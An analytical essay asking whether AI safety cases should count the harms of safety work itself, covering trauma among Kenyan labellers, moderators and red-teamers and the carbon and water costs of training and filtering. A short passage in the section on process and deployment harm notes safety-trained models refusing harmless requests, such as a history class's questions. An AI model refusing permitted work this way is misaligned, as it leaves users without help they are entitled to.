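# Should AI safety cases count the harms of making AI safe?

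## What a safety case claims and what the question asks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have written them for decades, and in the last few years some AI companies have begun using them in their release decisions. But making an AI model safe does some harm itself. People read and write disturbing material to train and test the model, and the computers use electricity and water. Safety cases usually leave this harm out. The question is whether developers and regulators should count it when they decide whether to release a model.

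ChatGPT is an example. Its predecessor, GPT-3, learned from text across the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, wanted a detector that would catch such text before a user saw it, and training one required examples that people had labelled. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for TIME magazine, Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm, starting in November 2021. Sama's workers in Kenya read and classified the passages, some of which described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

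About three dozen people did the work. Three of them said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. Even at Sama's figure, a labeller working five shifts a week would read a thousand passages in about three weeks. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Four interviews are too few to establish how common such harm was. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers contributed to the detector, and that it later built the detector into ChatGPT.

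Suppose OpenAI has to argue, to a regulator or to its own board, that ChatGPT is safe to release. The detector is good evidence for this. But a safety case of the usual form would leave out the man with the recurring visions, because of how people build these arguments.

### The parts of a safety case

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition from the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56. The standard requires a structured argument and a body of evidence that together make a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for the safety of a system in one stated use and environment. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide this into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models.) In plainer terms these are a top claim, the reasoning for it, the facts behind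 the reasoning, and the context in which the claim holds. For a chatbot, a very short version might run:

- Top claim: the chatbot is acceptably safe for adults to use as a general assistant.
- Argument: it seldom produces abusive or dangerous text, because its training taught it to refuse and a filter stops most of what gets through.
- Evidence: results on test prompts, the filter's measured error rates, and a report by outside testers who tried to break it.
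- Context: text only, through the company's own website, with the filter switched on, for the next twelve months.

To call a system "acceptably" safe, a safety case needs a standard for acceptable risk. In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, risk is unacceptable if the system has a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer has the burden of proof, so reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

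Buhl and colleagues also insist that a safety case be about outcomes. A developer cannot make one just by showing that it followed the best available testing procedure. Information about how a model was made is therefore used to support a claim about what the model will do. In their sketch, training on human feedback is part of the description of the system, and a report from outside testers is part of the evidence. The people who gave the feedback and did the testing have already finished that work when the developer makes the case.

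For the same finished chatbot, the top claim above would be equally true whether every labeller had come through the work untroubled or every one had fallen ill. The labellers' condition could matter to the case only indirectly, because exhausted or distressed people may label badly and a reviewer might then doubt the filter. In that case, their condition would matter as a sign of poor data rather than as harm.

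### Where the method came from

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the first adoption of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire. Other industries followed after accidents of their own. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in July 1988 killed 167 people, and the first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that regulations should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Railways adopted safety cases after accidents in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

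This reflected a change in how Britain regulates risk, which *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) describes across six industries. Under the older approach, a regulator wrote detailed technical rules and the operator followed them. Under the newer one, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that it has met the goal by whatever means suit the system. Critics say that this approach can turn into box-ticking and that nobody has good evidence that it works.

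The people killed on Piper Alpha were at work, so harm to workers is not new to safety cases. Unlike an oil platform's crew, labellers do much of their work before the system starts to run.

The flexibility appealed to people in AI. AISI reasons that the field moves fast and developers take different approaches to safety, so each should build an argument fitted to its own model and setting. Buhl and colleagues add that writing the argument out in full makes its gaps easier to find. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies for managing severe risks. But according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), adoption is still limited, and specialists disagree about whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI.

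### The safety measures and the work behind them

A safety measure is anything people do to make an AI system less harmful. Four kinds matter most here because each harms someone other than the user.

One is training on human ratings. The developer shows people pairs of answers and asks which is better, then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly with the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical overview, describes a version in which the training target is a weighted sum of scores from separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. People have to rate the pairs used to train the safety reward model, and those pairs are of very little use unless some of the answers are bad.

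Sama did labelling for filters. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built a filter for sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassing text. The team drew up categories and labelling instructions, checked the quality of the labels, and used active learning, in which software picks the examples that would be most useful for people to label next. The aim was to capture rare kinds of content. Presumably this also means that labellers see a much nastier mix than they would in a random sample of users' messages.

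Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can find and fix its faults. To do this well, they have to write as an abuser would and read the model's replies. Their reports end up in safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists red-teaming among the sources of behavioural evidence, along with tests and user studies.

Finally, filters keep running after release. One classifier may check a user's message before it reaches the chatbot, and another may check the answer, with each check using some computing power and therefore some electricity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such layers of input filters, output filters and monitors as increasingly common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives an example. The two models have identical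 weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block dangerous requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

AI models now do part of this work. In constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers based on written principles. People still do some of it too. In the same system card, Anthropic describes engaging crowd workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", which covers the rating and the red-teaming.

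### Process harm and deployment harm

Process harm arises in making or testing a system or its safety measures, as with the Sama worker's visions. Deployment harm is harm that the system causes once it is in use, such as when a chatbot encourages a user to hurt himself.

Safety measures can cause deployment harm as well as process harm. A model with heavy safety training may refuse to discuss historical violence with a history class, and Anthropic expects Fable's classifiers to block some harmless requests. This is deployment harm because it falls on users and comes from how the system behaves. A thorough safety review can detect it by testing the model.

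Harm from the electricity that runs a filter is harder to classify, because it occurs only after release but comes from operating the safety measure rather than from anything the chatbot does to anyone. The same is true of harm to people who review suspicious outputs while the model is in use. Grouping both with process harm seems most sensible, since that keeps the harms of producing safety together. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) do treat such reviewers as part of the system whose safety the developer must argue for. But the harm they want developers to rule out is catastrophe, for example thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and a reviewer's distress could never reach that threshold.

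A safety case could cover a model from its first day of training and still leave out process harm, such as harm to the labellers. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment, and they want them to cover a system's whole life, starting before development. But their examples of what to include, such as changing the training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, are decisions that affect how dangerous the finished system will be.

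### Safe, beneficial, and acceptably made

People who say that a chatbot is "fine to release" may mean that it is safe, that its benefits exceed its harms, or that its developer made it in an acceptable way. A chatbot can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

Judging whether a system is safe means comparing the risk that remains in use with some limit, and this comparison need not include benefits. A chatbot that refused nearly every request would be very safe but nearly useless, so the harm done in building it would have produced almost no benefit. A chatbot that gives medical advice, by contrast, might help a million people and badly mislead a hundred. Its benefits could far exceed its harms, but a regulator with a strict limit on serious injury could still find it unsafe.

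Whether a developer made a system acceptably depends on how it treated the people involved, as well as on the size of the harm. In the Sama case, much depends on how much choice and protection the workers had. OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that workers could opt out without penalty and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited. The workers described counselling as rare and unhelpful; Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time. One worker recalled that when Sama ended the contract early, the staff answered that the job was how they provided for their families. These facts bear on whether OpenAI and Sama acted acceptably, but not on whether ChatGPT is safe to use.

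Habli and colleagues similarly distinguish safety from acceptability. They treat safety as one ethical principle among several, and warn against unjustifiably compromising others, such as fairness and human autonomy, to achieve it. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes an ethics assurance case, which has the form of a safety case but the broader top claim that the use of the system is ethically acceptable.

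### What it means to count a harm

"Counting" is also ambiguous. Let B be the benefits of releasing a chatbot, D its deployment harm and P its process harm, and suppose for now that all three are measurable on a single scale.

One way to count process harm is to subtract it from the benefits, so that the decision-maker approves the release if B − D − P is above zero. Process harm then weighs as much as any other harm of the same size, and large enough benefits can outweigh it. This fits the judgement that benefits exceed harms.

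It can also mean making control of the harm a condition of approval. The decision-maker sets a limit on P, or requires protections such as exposure caps and a right to opt out, and refuses approval until the developer complies, however large B is. This is closer to the judgement that the developer made the system acceptably. The developer could write the condition into the safety case, by widening the top claim to "acceptably safe to make and to use", or meet it in a separate document.

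Counting the harm can also mean reporting it separately. The developer publishes what it knows about P, and the approval rule doesn't change. Anthropic's system card comes close to this. A paragraph in the introduction commits the company to fair pay and wellness standards for crowd workers, and the risk evaluations appear in later chapters. The paragraph describes protections but doesn't estimate the harm, so it tells readers more about how Anthropic intends to control P than about P itself.

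The choice can change the decision even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose B is 100, D is 30, P is 10, and the limit on process harm is 5. Under subtraction, the balance is 60 and the developer releases the chatbot. Under the condition, the developer must halve the harm to its workers before releasing it. Under separate reporting, the balance is 70 and the developer releases the chatbot, with the process harm of 10 on record.

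## Harms to the people who label data and test models

The process harm of 10 in that example is invented. To replace it with a real number, a developer would need to know how many people its safety work exposed to disturbing material, how many of them fell ill because of it, and for how long. The evidence is far from sufficient to establish these figures.

The best evidence concerns social-media moderators, who decide whether posts stay up on platforms such as Facebook and TikTok. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, describe how close moderation is to data labelling. Sama moderated for Facebook before it labelled for OpenAI, and some moderators' decisions become training data for automatic filters. But moderators see a lot of images and video, whereas the Sama workers who labelled for OpenAI read text. Most of the moderators in the survey had also done the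 job for more than a year. Rates of illness among moderators are therefore at best a rough guide to rates among labellers.

### How labelling causes harm

The Kenyan work for OpenAI's filter was fast and badly paid. A labeller had two to four minutes to read and classify each passage according to the workers, or nearly eight according to Sama. The headline of Perrigo's article put the pay at less than two dollars an hour.

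That contract has ended, but workers have continued to describe similar work. Ephantus Kanyugi, who has labelled images in Kenya since 2018, told AFP (2025) that labellers have to zoom in on and outline the wounds of dead people, and that nobody provided mental health support. *'A.I. Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes a Kenyan labeller who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame. It is unclear whether either man was working on a safety measure, but the material and conditions are much like those of people who are.

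Performance targets make it hard for workers to slow down or look away. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, lists impossible targets, wage deductions and extensive surveillance among the complaints of content reviewers and labellers. The group Equidem interviewed 113 labellers and moderators for a report published in May 2025, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). The summary in Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* includes a worker in Ghana who said that bonuses made up 72% of his income. A worker paid this way loses money by taking a break after a disturbing image.

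Several contracts often separate a developer from the people who label its data. Global Fairness Initiative's *Informality Accountability and Labor Rights for Data Workers in East Africa* (2026) argues that companies use layers of subcontracting to get cheap labour while avoiding responsibility for abuses. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that some Kenyan labellers on the platform Remotasks did not know it belonged to Scale AI, a large data supplier. A worker in that position would find it hard to complain to the developer, and the developer may have no record of who labelled its data.

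Secrecy makes these harms worse. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from the German development agency GIZ, says that non-disclosure agreements routinely stop workers from reporting harm or seeking redress, and that care from people trained in trauma is very scarce. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that crowdworkers, who pick up small tasks through online platforms, are less likely than employed moderators to have a human resources department or any mental health support.

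Since 2013 the American psychiatric manual has accepted repeated exposure to violence through a screen, including reading about it, as a possible cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) if the exposure is part of someone's job. But Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) point out in *I've Seen Enough* that only a small minority of people who go through a potentially traumatic event of any kind develop PTSD, about 4% by one estimate. So one can't infer the number of people harmed from the number exposed.

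### What has come out since 2023

More than 150 African moderators came together to found a union in 2023. According to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, Kanyugi and nine other data workers also wanted a union but found it difficult to form one under Kenyan conditions, so they set up the Data Labelers Association in early 2025 instead. The association had 800 members in October 2025 and 1,100 by June 2026.

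More than 100 moderators who had worked in Kenya sued Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta then moved its African moderation to Ghana, where The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) says conditions are even worse. If so, the lawsuits moved some of the harm to other people without reducing it.

In December 2024 the Guardian reported that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. This is alarming clinical evidence, but it is a count, not a rate. If most of those diagnosed were also suing, as seems likely, they were probably already in worse health than their colleagues.

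The most recent survey of AI labellers themselves is small. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports results from 57 volunteers in Kenya, surveyed with the Data Labelers Association. They earned around $200 in the previous month from their main employer or platform. Adjusted for hours, most earned more than the legal minimum for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover living and work costs. Six in ten called the work mentally exhausting, though this was self-reported and not a diagnosis. The labelling may not have been the only cause, because Meta had just ended its contract with Sama, putting more than 1,000 people out of work, and nine in ten respondents were worried about their future.

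Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok. On the CORE-10, a clinical questionnaire about distress over the past week, 55% scored in the moderate-to-severe or severe range. The average score was 21.9, compared with 10.7 in an earlier survey of 160 moderators elsewhere and 9.9 in the general population.

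The two groups of moderators do much the same job, so the gap between them suggests that working conditions matter a great deal. But some of the gap may come from recruitment. The earlier survey recruited through a technology company, while Abdelkadir and colleagues advertised in online groups for moderators, where people with grievances are probably overrepresented. They did find, however, that distress rose with how often people saw harmful material. Distress was also about four points lower among former moderators who had found other work, so unemployment may explain part of it.

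Gauthier and colleagues come closest to measuring the harm of the work itself, because they had a comparison group. They first surveyed 166 moderators employed through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Then, in the Seattle area, they compared 19 moderators with 26 people in data labelling or technical support whose jobs did not involve distressing material. (The labellers here are therefore the unexposed group.) The share of each group above the clinical threshold was:

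| Condition and measure | 166 international moderators | 19 US moderators | 26 US comparison workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PTSD, questionnaire | 26% | 26% | 15% |
| PTSD, clinical interview | not done | 5% | 0% |
| Depression, questionnaire | 48% | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, clinical interview | not done | 16% | 0% |
| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 18% | 11% | 38% |

The questionnaire flagged PTSD in five of the 19 American moderators, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one, so treating questionnaire rates as diagnoses may overstate the prevalence of PTSD several times over. Nearly a third of the comparison workers also scored above the threshold for depression, so the moderators' 42% rate cannot all be attributed to disturbing content.

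The interviews are still evidence of harm. Moderators had more severe PTSD symptoms than the comparison group, though mostly well below the level of a diagnosis. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, while none of the comparison workers did. Gauthier and colleagues did not assess anyone before they started the job, so the study can't rule out that the two groups already differed.

### Why red-teaming may be different

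Labellers read abuse that somebody else wrote, but red-teamers have to ask a model for it. A red-teamer might take on the persona of a racist or a trafficker, work out what that person would want from the model, try to get it, record how harmful the answer was, and start again. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues call this work "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), and argue that it can harm people in ways that viewing abuse does not.

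The argument begins with people who commit violence rather than witness it. American veterans who killed in war have more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers account for the groups' exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers have high rates of depression and anxiety. One explanation is moral injury, the guilt and shame that people feel after acting against their deep moral beliefs.

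Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming can harm the people who do it, even though they know they are hurting nobody. They point to a virtual reality experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman. The participants knew she wasn't real but showed bodily signs of stress anyway. The signs were weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text.

This makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that red-teaming causes lasting illness. A stress response during an experiment may be gone by the evening, and killing someone is very different from writing in the voice of a bigot. Red-teamers also have a good reason for what they do, which might protect them. A direct test would compare people who draw out abusive answers with people who only read the same answers, but Pendse and colleagues do not make that comparison.

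They go on to look for safeguards in four professions that share some part of the job:

| Part of the red-teamer's job | Profession compared | Safeguards proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Playing a malicious person | Actors | Exercises for stepping out of the role; group debriefing; separate accounts for testing |
| Imagining who could be hurt | Therapists | Varied assignments; seeing one's work as part of a shared effort |
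| Recording what the model produced | Conflict photographers | Learning one's own warning signs; rituals before and after; support staff who know the work |
| Doing it over and over | Content moderators | Less exposure; confidential support from peers; news of what the testing fixed |

They also suggest a professional body, on the model of the American actors' union, which could bargain for debriefing time and health insurance.

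There is little direct evidence about red-teamers. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate, label or test content and interviewed 22, but only nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did any red-teaming. Pendse and colleagues cite accounts from red-teamers of intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and moral injury, and of feeling worse about themselves as they got better at the job.

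In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans from regional universities, which many Koreans look down on. They asked the participants to spend 45 minutes prompting a chatbot to express prejudice against people like themselves. Distress and negative feelings were each about one standard deviation higher after the task than before, a large effect. Participants' regard for their own group fell, but their personal self-esteem did not change measurably. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or shame.

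But 14 of the 20 said they would have liked more time, and participants described a sense of agency from protecting others. Nobody later reported sustained distress. The researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, which commercial employers might not do. The study also had no comparison group. Participants faced insults aimed at themselves, so the result may not apply to a tester playing a fraudster.

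An early study at Anthropic is the main evidence on the other side. The company had several hundred crowdworkers try to make a chatbot behave badly, then surveyed their well-being and found that they felt positive about the task. The result deserves some weight because the group was far larger than Kim and colleagues' and was doing real testing for a developer. Anthropic had also consulted specialists about how to protect the workers. Still, crowdworkers who hate a task can stop doing it, so the answers from those who continue will be more positive than the average experience. Most likely, red-teaming is tolerable for many people when it is brief and voluntary, and bad for some.

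Who does the testing therefore matters. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes a workforce of salaried staff, contractors, crowdworkers and unpaid volunteers. More than 2,000 volunteers tested models at a single hacking conference in 2023. Salaried staff have job security but may not be able to refuse an assignment, while crowdworkers can refuse but lose the pay if they do, and have few protections. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, see companies shifting the work to outside suppliers, often overseas, as social-media platforms did with moderation. Because their paper is an essay and not a study, it gives better support for concern about where red-teaming is heading than for claims about how much harm it does now.

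### Which safeguards work

Counselling is the usual form of support, and workers often distrust it. Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed 15 of the moderators they had surveyed, and all found their employers' wellness programmes unhelpful. They said that what they told counsellors reached their managers. One moderator calculated that two therapists, each seeing people for 20 or 30 minutes, could meet at most 42 of the more than 200 employees on a shift. In the Equidem interviews, some workers said supervisors had threatened people who took more than an hour and a half of well-being breaks a week.

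Some programmes do better. In an earlier survey of moderators at an Asian contractor, 61% said the wellness service made them feel valued or heard. Pendse and colleagues cite another study in which moderators were less distressed if mental health services were available and if they talked to colleagues, but not if they used the services. The people who seek counselling are probably the ones in most distress, so this doesn't mean that counselling is useless. Low use doesn't show that the work is safe either, because people may stay away out of stigma or fear for their jobs. Gillespie and colleagues make this point about organisers who called a red-teaming event safe because nobody had visited the on-call therapists.

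If talking to other people helps, secrecy agreements are themselves a hazard. Gauthier and colleagues found that international moderators who had told fewer people about their work had worse symptoms of PTSD and depression. The causation could run the other way, since depressed people tend to withdraw. Even so, developers could easily let workers discuss how the job affects them without revealing what they tested or for whom.

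Zhang and colleagues list tools that soften the material by blurring images, turning them grey or muting the sound. Moderators in Africa told Abdelkadir and colleagues that greying out part of an image made them miss violations, which lowered their accuracy scores. Such tools can help only if the employer also relaxes the accuracy target. They also do little for people who label text, because they have to read a passage to classify it.

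Limits on hours are harder to judge. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours of distressing content and symptoms, but most of their moderators did about four hours a day or less, perhaps because employers already capped it. The finding therefore can't be extended to nine-hour shifts like those at Sama. In both samples, moderators who rated their workplace culture as poor tended to have worse depression. The researchers recommend capping exposure and improving the workplace together, which seems right because there is no strong evidence that either is enough by itself.

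Employers could also tell applicants what the job is. Some African moderators had answered advertisements for "customer service" or "translation" and learned only in training that they would be moderating content, after many had already moved to another country. Honest advertising lets vulnerable people stay away, but it won't prevent distress in those who accept the job. Kim and colleagues found distress among volunteers they had carefully warned.

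Outside pressure seems to get employers to engage. In 2023, Sama invited an assessment by Fairwork, a research project that scores companies on working conditions. That first assessment gave Sama no points. Sama then supplied further evidence for a follow-up, which Fairwork (2025) published in December. Better scores would be welcome, but they would measure contracts and policies, not workers' health.

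### What automation changes

The harm may shrink as AI models take over rating, labelling and testing, depending on which items the developer hands over to them.

Suppose five labellers each read 1,000 passages a week, 50 of them disturbing. The developer then brings in a model that reliably handles the easiest 80%, all of it harmless. One labeller can now read the remaining 1,000 passages, but they include all 250 disturbing ones, five times as many as she read before. The other four labellers no longer see any. If harm grows in proportion to exposure, the total harm is unchanged. If heavy exposure does disproportionate damage, automation has increased the total harm. If the model handles the worst passages instead, all the labellers are better off.

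There is some evidence that automation leaves people with the more distressing work. *Locating Risk* (2025) observes that as software takes over routine annotation, crowdworkers increasingly get sensitive tasks such as moderating hate speech, labelling material about trauma and simulating harmful behaviour. Pendse and colleagues expect the same in red-teaming, where automated tools would cover familiar attacks and people would look for whatever is too strange or extreme for the tools to find. Gillespie and colleagues add that a company that thinks of testing as automated may spend less on caring for its remaining testers.

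The moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed asked for software that would handle the most extreme material itself and warn them about the type of content coming next. Developers could do this today for material that is extreme but easy to recognise. Material that is both extreme and ambiguous is harder, because models judge it least reliably and human labels for it are most useful.

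People are certainly still involved in the work. But Anthropic's September 2026 system card doesn't give the number of crowdworkers the company used or the amount of disturbing text they saw, so outsiders can't tell whether the workers' exposure has gone up or down.

### How many people, how much harm and for how long

Almost no one has estimated how many people are exposed. About three dozen worked on the Sama contract for OpenAI, but AFP reports that millions of people worldwide feed information into AI models, and Kanyugi says his association met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months. Most of these people presumably label things like street scenes and shopping receipts. The number who read abuse so that a chatbot won't produce it could be a few thousand or many times that.

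The estimate of how much more harm moderators suffer than a comparison group comes from Gauthier and colleagues' study of 45 Americans. On the questionnaire, PTSD was 11 percentage points more common among the moderators. If two of the five moderators above the threshold had scored slightly lower, the difference would have disappeared. Most of these workers earned over $90,000 a year, so the study doesn't show how the same material affects someone in Nairobi earning $200 a month.

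Anyone converting the harm into years of healthy life lost also needs to know how long it lasts. Three months after the first interviews, the American moderators still had more severe PTSD symptoms than the comparison group, but the difference in depression had gone. In the African survey, 16 of the 34 TikTok moderators who had left the job were in moderate-to-severe or severe distress, compared with 14 of the 44 still doing it, and distress was no lower in people who had left longer ago. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the harm lasts for years or the people who were suffering most were the ones who quit. There is even less evidence on how long harm lasts in red-teamers, because Kim and colleagues took their last measurements on the day of the test.

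## Life-cycle assessment and the environmental cost of safety work

The environmental side of process harm is easier to measure than the harm to labellers, because data centres meter their electricity and there is an agreed method, life-cycle assessment, for totalling a product's impacts from raw materials to disposal. The international standard ISO 14040 sets out the method's framework, and ISO 14044 sets out the detailed requirements. Researchers have used it on manufactured goods for decades and on language models for only a few years. They now have reasonable estimates for several whole models, but the share due to safety work is much less certain.

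### The four stages

In the first stage, goal and scope, the assessor picks a functional unit, the amount of service to which all the impacts will refer. For a light bulb, this might be 1,000 hours of light at a given brightness. For language models, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, suggest a set of trained models for a developer or a processed batch of queries for a customer. Safety complicates the choice because a chatbot with a filter provides a different service from one without. Comparing them per answer would count the filter's impacts but ignore its benefit. A fairer unit would be "one answer from a chatbot that meets a stated limit on abusive text".

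The assessor also sets the system boundary, which determines what activities count. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) is unusually explicit about its boundary. It counts the computers, storage, power equipment and cooling used to train Lucie, a French model, on the Jean Zay supercomputer, including the manufacture of all this equipment. It leaves out the building and the staff's work for lack of data, and postpones the model's use to a later report.

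The second stage is the inventory, a list of physical flows such as kilowatt-hours, litres and kilograms of metal. Training Lucie used 574,564 hours of time on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing). This was about 5% of the yearly total for that part of the machine, so Léobet and colleagues assigned Lucie about 5% of the year's electricity and 5% of a year's share of the manufacturing, which they spread over ten years for the computers and twenty for the cooling system.

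Impact assessment, the third stage, converts these flows into effects. For example, a kilogram of one leaked refrigerant counts as 1,430 kilograms of carbon dioxide because it warms the climate so strongly. The total is in carbon dioxide equivalent, or CO2e. The figure for electricity varies widely by location. A kilowatt-hour in France emitted 21.7 grams in 2024, while the utility in Austin, Texas, that powers another cluster discussed below reports 332 grams. Lucie's training came to 21 tonnes, but would have come to roughly 180 tonnes with Austin's electricity.

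Assessors can convert flows into other effects, such as depletion of metals or years of healthy life lost. These effects do not include a labeller's distress, which a separate method called social life-cycle assessment covers.

In the last stage, interpretation, the assessor works out which parts of the life cycle contribute most and tests how far the result depends on the assumptions. For the Jean Zay machines, 54% of the yearly footprint came from electricity and 46% from manufacturing and minor sources such as refrigerant leaks. An assessor who measured only electricity would have missed that 46%, but would have missed only about 5% in Austin, because the electricity there is much dirtier.

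### How the boundary changes the result

The most detailed accounts for a whole development process are for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, recorded the final training runs and also everything that preceded them, including failed runs and experiments with different settings. Adding one activity at a time gives the following totals:

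| System boundary for Olmo 3 | Tonnes of CO2e |
| --- | --- |
| Final training runs only | 647 |
| Plus experiments and failed runs | 3,404 |
| Plus generating artificial training data | 4,079 |
| Plus manufacture of the hardware | 4,251 |

Most developers who publish any figure publish the one in the first row, which here is 15% of the figure in the last row. Excluding synthetic data, experiments and failed runs took 82% of the GPU-hours. This pattern is probably not limited to research institutes. Denain and Wu, cited by Morrison, Smith and Strubell, estimated from financial disclosures that final runs account for only 10–23% of research computing spending at three major AI companies.

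Water figures depend even more on where the boundary is drawn. Olmo 3 consumed about 15,900 cubic metres, nearly all of it at the power stations, because the data centre has a closed cooling loop that evaporates nothing. If the assessors had counted only cooling water, they would have reported zero for the computing. The published figure for Lucie, 76 cubic metres, covers only water consumed on site and leaves out the power stations. They would add roughly 450 cubic metres, based on the French average that Léobet and colleagues give for water used in generating electricity.

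None of the figures for Olmo 3 or Lucie include use. To include it, Fernandez and colleagues propose a formula for the impact of one unit of service, which for a single answer is:

impact per answer = running the model + share of hardware manufacture + (experiments + training) ÷ answers over the model's lifetime

The last term shrinks as people use the model more. If the Olmo 3 models gave a billion answers between them, the 4,251 tonnes would add about 4 grams to each answer, and if they gave 100 billion, it would add about 0.04 grams. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) simulated use of an earlier generation and found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 would have to answer between 1 billion and 21 billion requests before use emitted as much as its final training run. The range is wide because a processor that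 handles many requests at once uses far less electricity for each.

The most popular chatbots pass that point quickly. Fernandez and colleagues cite company reports that running models takes 70% of AI power at Meta and 60% at Google. For a widely used model, a filter that checks every answer could easily have a larger environmental cost than any safety work done once during training.

### Published figures for whole models

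The published totals differ by a factor of almost a thousand:

| Model | CO2e, tonnes | Water, m³ | What the total covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucie 7B (2026) | 21 | 76 | Initial training and hardware; cooling water only |
| OLMo series, up to 13 billion parameters (2025) | 493 | 2,769 | Final runs, experiments and hardware |
| Olmo 3 (2026) | 4,251 | 15,887 | The same, plus artificial data and much more training after the initial phase |
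| Mistral Large 2 (2025) | 20,400 | 281,000 | Training, hardware and apparently some use |

The 493 tonnes for the 2025 OLMo series consist of 312 for final runs, 159 for experiments and 22 for hardware. This total is a lower bound, because Morrison, Na and colleagues measured the power used by the GPUs but not by the rest of the servers. The 2026 accounts correct for this with a standard multiplier of 1.74. So part of the increase between the two generations comes from better measurement, though most comes from larger models and a longer development process.

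The Mistral figure of 20,400 tonnes comes from Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), which states that the assessment complies with ISO 14040 and 14044. Mistral calls this the footprint of training but also describes it as the impact "after 18 months of usage", so the split between training and use is unclear. Mistral puts a 400-token reply (a few paragraphs) at 1.14 grams. At that rate, half the total would equal about nine billion replies, so training probably accounts for most of it unless use was very heavy. *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025), by Mistral's consultants Carbone 4, names electricity as the main source of emissions. It adds that hardware manufacture accounts for a significant share, which is hard to measure because chip makers publish so little.

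Google published figures for use alone in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025 consumed 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, emitted 0.03 grams of CO2e and used 0.26 millilitres of water. Counting only the active AI chips in the most efficient data centres reduces the electricity figure to 0.10 watt-hours. The higher figure also includes ordinary processors, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and cooling.

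Mistral's reply therefore appears to emit 38 times as much carbon as Google's and to use 170 times as much water. Much of that gap comes from accounting. Google deducts the clean electricity it buys, while Mistral uses the average for the local grid. With the grid average that Elsworth and colleagues report for Google's own data centres, the Gemini prompt's emissions rise to about 0.09 grams. Google also counts only cooling water. Its figures are for a median prompt, which has no fixed length, whereas Mistral's are for a 400-token reply.

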